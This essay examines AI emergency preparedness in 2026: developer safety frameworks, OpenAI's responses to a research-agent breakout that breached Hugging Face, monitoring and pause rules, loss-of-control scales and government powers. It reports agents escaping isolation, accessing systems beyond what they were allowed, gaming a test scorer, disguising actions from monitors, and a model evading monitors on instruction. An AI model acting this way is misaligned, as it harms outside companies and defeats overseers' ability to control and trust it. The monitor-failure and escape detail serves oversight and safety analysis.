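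The frameworks were also too vague about emergencies for anyone to declare one within 15 minutes, as a nuclear plant's shift manager must be able to do. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing development, but did not make clear who would make the final decision. For loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it, they mostly described research they hoped to do.

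### GPT-6 Astra crosses a threshold

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal.

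OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the safeguards the next day. OpenAI was moving Astra into more isolated test environments, restricting its access to networks and tools, and strengthening the encryption of its weights. It had begun monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security standard.

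OpenAI took another 25 days to decide that Astra had reached the threshold. If it had waited for that decision, Astra would have run under weaker controls during that time. Earthquake researchers recommend a low alert threshold for much the same reason.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of its ability to exploit known software flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected web browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.

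OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. It had trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more often. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Automated monitors check Astra's reasoning and actions and stop activity that looks unauthorised. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities, and OpenAI planned to widen access for defensive work later.

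OpenAI warned that these safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including the work of people defending computer networks. It plans to adjust them to reduce such interruptions, but it gave no end date for the safeguards, which are now part of Astra's baseline.

Monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control than Sol over its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI told it to. Without such instructions, it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol did.

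Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Mengesha and colleagues point out that thresholds differ substantially between developers and that nobody can reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. OpenAI itself ran the main tests, interpreted the results and decided when its safeguards were good enough.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded with measures that its Preparedness Framework had not set out in detail. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

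OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each research task before letting it resume. It also paused some reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards by trial and error.

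| What OpenAI paused | Trigger | Duration | Test for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tasks that ran code or used internet tools | Hugging Face break-in | Varied by task | Safe to run under the new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| Internal work with Astra below the new security standard | Possible Critical cyber ability | Varied by task | Work meets the standard |
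| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Hugging Face break-in and signs of Astra's ability | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model's unauthorised internet access on 20 September | 11 days | Internet access removed; defences tested |

The September pause began after a model in training exploited a mistake in network settings to reach the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that before training resumed on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found.

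These pauses responded to a known fault, as did the American aviation directives prompted by a weakness at a foreign airport. Engineers could therefore repeat the break-in to see whether it still worked, though this test is less useful against undiscovered flaws.

OpenAI also wrote its own tests and judged whether it had passed them. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier that year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

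ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI agreed in November to give four outside evaluators, including METR, access to its internal models and systems. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. If evaluators like METR already have access when the next emergency begins, they could check the step-down test before OpenAI restarts training.

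Several emergency measures have become standing rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company now believes it should train its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI monitors all internal use of these models with tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. It also held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such reinforcement learning run.

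The stronger baseline takes substantial computing power. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models being monitored. Monitoring finds nothing on most days, but it is hard to reserve for emergencies because developers need its evidence to decide when to activate every other measure.

OpenAI has also written some emergency measures in advance. If its monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the suspicious activity. Pausing is therefore the default when they are unsure, but it applies only to that activity, so a false alarm need not stop the whole company.

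According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI has a central control system for its research that puts a stop order into effect within 35 seconds. If the system fails, it blocks requests to the models it controls. Outside the research systems, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents.

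Anthropic took emergency measures as well. In a post of 31 August 2026, it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, but that Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Outsiders need to know the reason for a delay to tell whether it is an emergency measure or only a sensible precaution.

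InfoCom also reported new proposals by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, for shared industry standards. A developer would have to prove that its safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. For the first threshold, the test would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist acknowledged that these scores are hard to compare between companies. The standards would again use capability triggers. They could make the baseline more consistent between companies, but would not specify how to respond to a sudden wave of attacks.

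### Proposals for a graded response

The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers write escalation procedures, practise them regularly and prepare quick, flexible containment measures. OpenAI's 30-minute rule covers part of this, but only for activity that its own monitors detect.

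The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale for judging how serious the evidence of loss of control has become. The scale has five warning levels above normal operation and uses seven signs, including deception, resistance to shutdown and attempts to acquire resources without permission.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs in research, testing or real use |
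| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, deliberate concealment, or measurable harm |
| 5 | Failed controls, ineffective corrections and large-scale harm |

This is a threat scale, like the British one, so governments and companies could each choose a response to suit their own systems. But it has no rule for lowering the level. The Institute reports that all seven signs have already appeared both in experiments and in real use, so the level is at least 2. It could stay there indefinitely unless someone decides how long an incident should count. The American threat level for air travel stayed at orange for years because nobody made a similar decision.

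The Hugging Face break-in is also hard to place on the scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but it affected a real company, which could suggest level 4. A duty officer could not settle which level applies in the middle of the night, so the scale would be more useful for a monthly assessment by analysts than as an automatic trigger.

Stix and colleagues warn that without an agreed definition of loss of control, people may "cry wolf" over minor events. They distinguish *deviation*, which causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain, from *bounded* loss of control, which causes great damage and is difficult to contain, and from *strict* loss of control, which is permanent and could mean human extinction.

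*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) ranks incidents by the response they need. Class 0 incidents need measures no broader than shutting down a single data centre. Class 1 incidents need restrictions on wider infrastructure, such as closing cloud regions or disconnecting networks. Class 2 incidents need critical infrastructure, including electricity, to be shut down, and catastrophic damage to be accepted to prevent something worse.

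He also recommends different methods for accidents and for AI systems that work against their operators. For an accident, such as many agents interacting too quickly for people to follow, he proposes *circuit breakers* that stop the system automatically and are easy to reset, much as a stock exchange halts trading when prices fall sharply. For a system that resists control, he recommends that people authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Otherwise a hidden copy could start again as soon as they lift the measures.

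This is good advice about stepping down, but it is harder to apply at the start, because people may need days to find out whether they are facing an accident or an adversary. The classes don't help them decide, since Gruetzemacher defines class 1 as an incident serious enough to merit class 1 restrictions and leaves detection and verification outside his framework. A developer could start with an automatic stop in either case, and make it easy to reset only after finding an accidental cause.

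For incidents within a developer's own service, Neilon describes a more practical scheme from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Its four stages are prepare, monitor and analyse, execute, and recover. During preparation, staff work out what could go wrong, choose triggers such as unusual patterns of use, and write down who will do what. After an incident, they fix the cause, check the model again and record what they learned.

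The scheme also lists restrictions that a developer can use separately or together. The developer can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, switch off certain features, forbid certain uses, or withdraw the model. In Neilon's example, a group uses a model to help with a cyberattack. The developer blocks the group's accounts if it can identify them, and otherwise limits access to customers it has already checked.

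### An illustrative plan for a coding agent

A hypothetical company runs a coding agent on its own servers for thousands of business customers. Its baseline includes a monitor on every session and the ability to pause one customer's agents within a minute. Beyond the baseline, it has prepared three further levels of measures that it can activate.

| | Tightened | Restricted | Suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
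| Measures | Stricter misuse filters; human approval of a few risky actions | Verified users only; no internet access; fewer tools; rollback if a new version is at fault | All agents stop; customers can still download their work |
| Trigger | Misuse flags at three times the normal rate for an hour, or a credible outside warning | A confirmed break-in by an agent, or the same unauthorised behaviour in three unrelated accounts | Agents still exceed their limits under restriction, or the monitor fails |
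| Owner | Duty engineer | Incident commander | Incident commander |
| Time limit | 72 hours unless the incident commander renews | 24 hours unless a senior executive renews | Executive review every 12 hours; no automatic restart |
| Step-down test | Flags below 1.5 times the normal rate for 24 hours, and any warning resolved | Staff know the cause, and a repeat of the incident fails | Someone outside the product team confirms the fix; agents return under restricted measures for 48 hours |

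Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, the monitor flags a customer's agent for guessing passwords on a stranger's server. The system automatically pauses that customer's agents. By 2:20 the monitor has flagged the same behaviour in three unrelated accounts, so the incident commander activates the restricted level and cuts every agent off from the internet, which stops the attempts.

By Saturday evening, engineers have found a web page containing hidden instructions that agents followed when they read it. They block the technique and confirm that the attack now fails in a sealed copy of the service. The commander then lowers security to the tightened level. If the engineers had needed longer, a senior executive would have had to renew the restrictions by 2:20 a.m. on Sunday.

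The cost-loss rule can help set the triggers. Suppose an alert suggests that agents may be breaking into other companies' networks. If the attack were real and nobody intervened, it would cause $40 million of damage over the next two hours. These figures are also invented.

| Level | Cost for two hours | Share of damage prevented | Better than the next milder option if the chance of a real attack is above |
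|---|---|---|---|
| Tightened | $20,000 | 20% | 0.25% |
| Restricted | $400,000 | 70% | 1.9% |
| Suspended | $4 million | 95% | 36% |

Suspending the service rather than restricting it costs an extra $3.6 million and prevents an extra 25% of the damage, or $10 million, so the company should do it only if the chance of a real attack is above 36%. Under the plan, the company therefore suspends the whole service only when agents keep exceeding their limits or the company can no longer see what they are doing.

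Pausing one customer is much cheaper. If it costs $500 and would prevent the same 95% of the damage, because only that customer's agents are involved, it is worthwhile when the chance of a real attack is above about 1 in 76,000. The company can therefore let software pause individual customers on weak evidence and reserve its most senior people for decisions that affect all customers.

Each measure has weaknesses that the company should address before using it. Stricter misuse filters block some legitimate work, so staff need to know roughly how much before switching the filters on. People asked to approve too many actions may stop checking them carefully, so the plan requires human approval for only a few, such as deleting a database or changing a live system.

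Limiting access to verified users during an emergency is of little use if the company only starts checking identities then, because honest customers would have to wait. As part of its baseline, the company should verify anyone who may need access during an attack, such as a hospital's security team.

Agents should also have few permissions to begin with. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the access it needs for its task, and asking whether it needs a given tool. An agent that fixes a spelling mistake on a web page doesn't need the password to the payroll system. If agents have less access day to day, the company has less to take away in an emergency, and taking it away causes less disruption.

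Rolling back to an older model can make things worse. In one set of OpenAI's tests, run without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding security systems 56% of the time when it faced very hard tasks, while Astra never did. Replacing Astra with Sol would give attackers a less capable model, but possibly a less obedient one. Rollback is therefore best when the new version clearly introduced the fault and staff have tested the old one with current safeguards.

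The company also has to prove that its measures work. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked AI developers whether they had tested a worldwide rollback within 12 hours, practised restricting particular features and held a live emergency drill in the past year. It also asked whether they had a named incident commander and a duty roster covering every hour of the week. The invented company would need all of these because its restricted level begins at 2:20 on a Saturday morning.

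Tightened and restricted measures lapse unless someone renews them, which protects customers from an emergency that continues out of habit. Suspension does not lapse, because a dangerous agent could then restart if an executive missed a meeting. Gruetzemacher argues that a circuit breaker should leave systems disconnected if it fails, and the same reasoning applies here. Executives must still justify the suspension every 12 hours, but it continues unless they decide to end it. Letting restricted measures lapse is also risky if staff have not found the cause, so the executive should decide whether to renew them before the time limit arrives.

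### Where transport is a poor guide

A 12-hour deadline like the one in Boston's port would often be too long for AI, because an agent could do serious damage in that time. Gruetzemacher warns that some incidents may move faster than people can decide. AI developers therefore need automatic first steps more often than ports do. They also need permission to skip levels, as governments can with ports.

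Suspending an AI service can also harm its users more than a slower airport queue harms travellers. A hospital's software or a bank's fraud checks may rely on the model, with no immediate replacement. Restricting cyber features is especially awkward because network defenders need them most during a wave of attacks. Neilon recommends contingency plans for backup service. A developer could also agree beforehand with essential customers on a reduced service that would stay available during most emergencies.

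India's shipping authority could raise security at ports without slowing trains or closing schools. But the same AI model may serve all three, so a threat to one sector can lead to restrictions in all of them. The developer may not know which customers use the model for dangerous or essential work. It could ask customers to declare such uses in advance, then apply measures by type of use as well as by user.

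Transport security also assumes that the danger comes from people, whereas an AI incident may come from the system the company is trying to protect. An agent, unlike a ship, may look for gaps in the controls around it. Staff cannot rely on the agent's word that it is safe to resume, and a quiet period may mean only that it has stopped doing things the monitors can see. Independent logs and repeated attempts to reproduce the incident are better evidence for deciding whether to return to baseline measures.

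None of the plan's activated measures would work for a model whose weights the company had published. Anyone can copy such a model and run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot block users, tighten filters or suspend the service. Neilon notes that developers have few or no ways to restrict a model after releasing its weights. The same is true of stolen weights. A developer therefore has to decide before publishing weights whether the model would be safe without emergency measures.

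## Why did OpenAI's alerts in 2026 not stop its agents sooner?

OpenAI's staff had three chances to stop its agents before the agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A team saw an agent breaking the rules in May, a monitoring tool raised an alert in June, and in early July responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes what staff did each time.

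OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents' hacking test from the internet, but the agents got out. It had also switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the agents' activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

### Seven weeks of warnings

At different times, OpenAI's staff did not notice the danger, did not believe in it or had no clear duty to act.

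| Date | What staff learned | What they did | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an improvised message board, and agents had gone online without permission | The warning did not lead to an effective response | No clear duty to act |
| 27 June | A tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required | Danger not believed |
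| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | Repaired the service; resumed hacking tests on 7 July | Cause not understood |
| 11–13 July | Nothing, while agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing | Not noticed |
| 19 July | A tool flagged unusual account activity | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours later | Slow response |

The team noticed the problem in May, but OpenAI's rules for reporting such problems were weak. Leaving notes for other agents is both odd model behaviour, which interests alignment researchers, and a breach of isolation, which interests the security team. Each group may have thought the other would handle it. OpenAI has since acknowledged that such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents.

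Agents took administrator control of the internal service on 26 June. An alert the next day led responders to investigate. They correctly traced the activity to a hacking test, but did not think it was dangerous enough to stop. The purpose of the test probably made this mistake easier, because signs of hacking can look like the test going to plan when a company has asked a model to hack.

On 5 July, staff took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses they knew about. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. But just after midnight UTC on 8 July, soon after the hacking tests resumed, agents were online again.

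The repair had closed one way out, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. Agents rarely gave up on them, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on the July message board were among those 198. The invented company in the previous section lifts its restrictions only when an attempt to repeat the incident fails and staff know the cause. OpenAI had some evidence that the old route no longer worked but did not yet understand why its agents kept trying to get out.

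The leaders of the July response did not know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered, and they treated the incident mainly as a flaw in one piece of software. They could have learned more from their colleagues, since one team had seen the board in May and the people who investigated the June alert had seen it too.

Nobody at OpenAI noticed the break-in itself. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it used them mostly on internal coding work and many of its training runs. They did not cover these hacking tests, which were designed to bring out some of the models' most dangerous abilities.

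METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main July message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, so there should have been no messages. A simple count of messages could have triggered an alert within hours, without anyone having to judge what the agents intended.

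Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual internal activity at 12:03 UTC, but responders only began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* noted.

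On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face and blocked the test altogether. Finding every copy of the research model took longer. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, but they later found another copy in light use and shut it down on 29 July.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's new rules require staff to act and give them less time to decide. In August, some of the rules were in force and others were still planned.

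| Rule or tool | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds a concern | Goal |
| Page staff at any hour for the gravest alerts | In force |
| Pause the activity unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | In force, as an expectation of staff |
| End a test automatically if nobody answers the page | In development |
| Find and halt tests anywhere in the company | In development |
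| Define which behaviour staff must escalate, and who decides | In development |

The rules first applied to training and tests that gave tools to models at least as capable as Sol. In August, OpenAI extended them to all use of Astra with tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

The two 30-minute periods run one after the other, so an agent could keep working for an hour after the monitor first flagged it. An hour's delay would have been short enough in July, when the agents spent days on their attack, but it could be too long for an agent that can do damage in a few minutes.

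CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reported that unresolved problems would automatically pause the work. OpenAI's wording is weaker, because the company expects people to order the pause. If the person on duty sleeps through the alert, the activity continues unless another safeguard stops it. Automatic termination would stop the activity without waiting for a person to respond.

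By November, OpenAI had built part of what it had promised. According to The Insider, every research task now has an identifier in OpenAI's central control system, and the software that runs the model must get permission from that system before it produces an answer. A monitoring model can itself trigger a stop. The 35-second delay occurs because the system briefly stores earlier permissions, and OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero. OpenAI also searches for models running outside the system, which should make forgotten copies easier to find.

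The pause rule would have mattered most on 27 June. Responders had established that the activity was real, so they could not have dismissed the alert as false and would have had to pause the test. But the rule applies only to likely violations of a critical security boundary, and someone might have decided that suspicious activity inside the research network did not qualify. The planned definitions should help because they include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents.

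The rule would have helped less on 5 July, when staff did stop the agents but restarted them too soon. OpenAI has promised clearer rules about who can approve a restart. It also needs to specify what evidence that person should see.

### Who pays for a mistake

Before July, an on-call engineer who was unsure could let a test continue, and if she was wrong, much of the harm could fall on outsiders such as Hugging Face. Under the new rule, she should pause the test when unsure. False alarms then leave OpenAI with idle computers and delayed research, which gives it a reason to improve its monitors.

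Under the cost-loss rule, staff should need strong evidence to keep a test running. Suppose, with invented figures, that a needless pause costs $100,000, an escape costs $50 million, and a pause prevents 90% of that loss. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real escape is above about 0.22%, or 1 in 450, so an engineer who is 99% sure that an alert is false should still pause the test. OpenAI's requirement that staff determine "conclusively" that an alert is false is therefore sensible.

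A high false-alarm rate would make this arrangement hard to sustain. A team that needs the full 30 minutes for each alert can examine at most 48 a day, working around the clock. With 60 alerts a day, 12 would time out unexamined, and the resulting pauses would cost $1.2 million a day on the figures above. Managers would soon want to narrow the definition of a grave alert, and staff might start declaring alerts false after a quick glance, as people often do once they are used to false alarms. The rule would then stop providing protection even though it was still in force.

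OpenAI tries to avoid this by using several layers of automated review. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the system as OpenAI explained it on 29 October. For some activity, a lightweight first check flags anything that might be a problem, even if that means some false alarms. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of what passes this check for further review, to look for missed problems. For its most advanced training runs and internal coding work, OpenAI skips the first check and uses an AI reviewer that reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions.

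If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigative agent looks at the wider context, including what the test was for. That could help distinguish a model hacking its assigned target from one hacking the company, a judgement staff got wrong on 27 June.

Each layer can also discard a real warning. If the reviewer and the investigator each forwarded 95% of the real escapes they saw, staff would hear about only about 90% of them. OpenAI could measure how often real warnings are lost by planting fake escapes, as Anthropic planted dangerous commands among its permission prompts. It could also recheck a random sample of alerts that staff dismissed, and count how often staff pause work over false alarms.

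### The claim of a day's warning

OpenAI claims that if its present monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team before the agents breached Hugging Face. When the company later tested this by replaying the recorded activity, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

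The claim is plausible because the agents often wrote down what they were doing. One described the attack on Hugging Face in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", then carried on. Even a fairly simple monitor that reads reasoning could have flagged that. Staff would also have had time to act if an alert had arrived many hours later than it did in the replay.

But OpenAI made the claim about its own system, after it knew what to look for. While investigating the incident, it improved its monitors' ability to find the kinds of behaviour involved. If the deployed system includes those improvements, the replay tests it on a case that helped shape it, and a future escape may look different.

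It is also unclear which escape the replay counts from. In OpenAI's timeline, agents got back online more than three days before the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's servers. About 44 hours before that leak, they ran their own code in an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company. An alert 30 hours before the leak would have been too late for that customer.

Agents may also learn to hide what they do. METR found that agents had successfully disguised actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it saw affected the logs that its scorers and monitors read. Even so, a monitor that depends on accurate transcripts would be less useful against an agent that tried to deceive it.

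Most importantly, people who are paged may not stop the agents. OpenAI's tool alerted staff two weeks before the break-in, but they let the test continue. The extra day would have prevented the attack only if staff had followed something like the new pause rule.

### Outside assessments

METR and Redwood provide the best independent evidence of what the agents did, but OpenAI's response, including its investigation process and planned fixes, was outside their remit. They also did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, with help from AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR stated that nothing important to the conclusions was removed without a note saying so.

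METR also found that, contrary to a common account, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they already had a way to generate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they took four hours to find that way. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore not have removed their reason to attack.

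Journalists judged OpenAI more harshly than it judged itself. Axios wrote that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and noted that the company had not disclosed the instructions it gave the agents. Without those instructions, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had clearly told the agents what was off limits.

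OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its blog post on the same day it wrote "should have". "Should have" is fairer for May and June. In early July, staff did respond, but they mistakenly restarted the tests before they understood the problem.

Several critics wanted more evidence from inside the company. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release details of the attack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported that he also wants the law to make companies publish records of what their engineers asked and their agents did. A reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*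 called for the kind of access and editorial independence that America's National Transportation Safety Board has in crash investigations.

METR wants independent investigators to look for root causes and judge whether a developer's fixes would address them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. To find out why staff let the test continue despite the alerts, investigators would need to interview those on call on 27 June and read their messages to each other, because the staff's reasons cannot be found in the agents' transcripts.

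### The first real test

The 20 September incident is better evidence that the new monitoring works than the replay, because nobody knew in advance what the model would do. During training, the model got online and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. In July, OpenAI had taken more than a week to learn that its agents had left their environment.

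This time people noticed the alert, believed it and acted, and the September training pause followed. But the isolation had still failed, two months after OpenAI began to strengthen it, and the monitor caught the model only after it had reached the outside world. It is also impossible to tell from one detection how many escapes the monitor misses. OpenAI's models still regularly try to break out of its research systems, so the company could measure how many of these attempts the monitor flags, and how quickly, and let an outside evaluator check the results.

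## What could governments order in an AI emergency?

In 2026, OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and restart its agents. Governments can sometimes force a developer to stop, but in the most dramatic case so far, in June, American officials had to use an export law. In early December, federal and Californian powers designed for AI emergencies were still proposals.

### Telling the government

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, lets AI companies and the public report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty from companies that break the law (California Governor's Office, 2025). Developers must normally report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

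The threshold for a report is high. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, which according to CalMatters means a single event capable of killing more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless the deception happens during a test designed to provoke it.

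The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so only the deception category could easily have covered it. OpenAI's agents disguised some of their actions, but lawyers could dispute whether this made a catastrophe more likely. American nuclear plants, by contrast, must report many faults that put no one in danger.

SB 53 does not let officials order a model to stop. It does require large developers to also send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law's text, from the California Legislature, exempts the summaries and the incident reports from public records requests. The exemption encourages companies to be frank, but it stops outsiders from checking what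 the state knew.

### Powers in Europe and China

The European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market since August 2026, under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act. It can ask developers to comply with their legal duties, to reduce a serious risk that the Commission has found by evaluating the model, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but a developer that refuses one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

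The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, who can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. This process is better suited to a model that has become too dangerous for its safeguards than to an attack already under way. The Article sets no deadline in hours and lists no events that call for immediate action.

China included AI in its national emergency plan of February 2025. Chinese emergency law sorts most emergencies into four grades, from "general" to "especially major", and the grade helps determine which level of government leads the response. The law also divides emergency work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response, and recovery. These phases resemble the four stages Neilon described for AI developers.

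China added AI to its general emergency plan, which gave officials a chain of command before they needed one. But severity grades that work for floods and factory explosions are harder to apply to a model that has copied itself to unknown computers and has not yet hurt anyone. Officials would need more specific criteria to grade such an incident quickly.

### The American order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer networks. Three days later, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version.

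The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models available.

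In a letter to the company that Reuters saw, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The order was much broader than that threat, applying equally to a Russian intelligence officer and a hospital's security team in Canada.

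Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the government control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. He used an "is informed" letter, which requires a particular company to get a licence for a particular export. Giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology can also count as an export, which is how the order applied to Anthropic's staff. Like a TSA security directive, such a letter takes effect without public comment. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

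An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Other experts doubted that it applied. Anthropic's customers send requests to a model that runs on the company's computers, but they never receive the model. Export rules do not normally cover this kind of remote access. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as expanding laws on the transfer of technology to cover its mere use.

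### What the government knew

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a *jailbreak*, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the order did not explain the security concern in detail.

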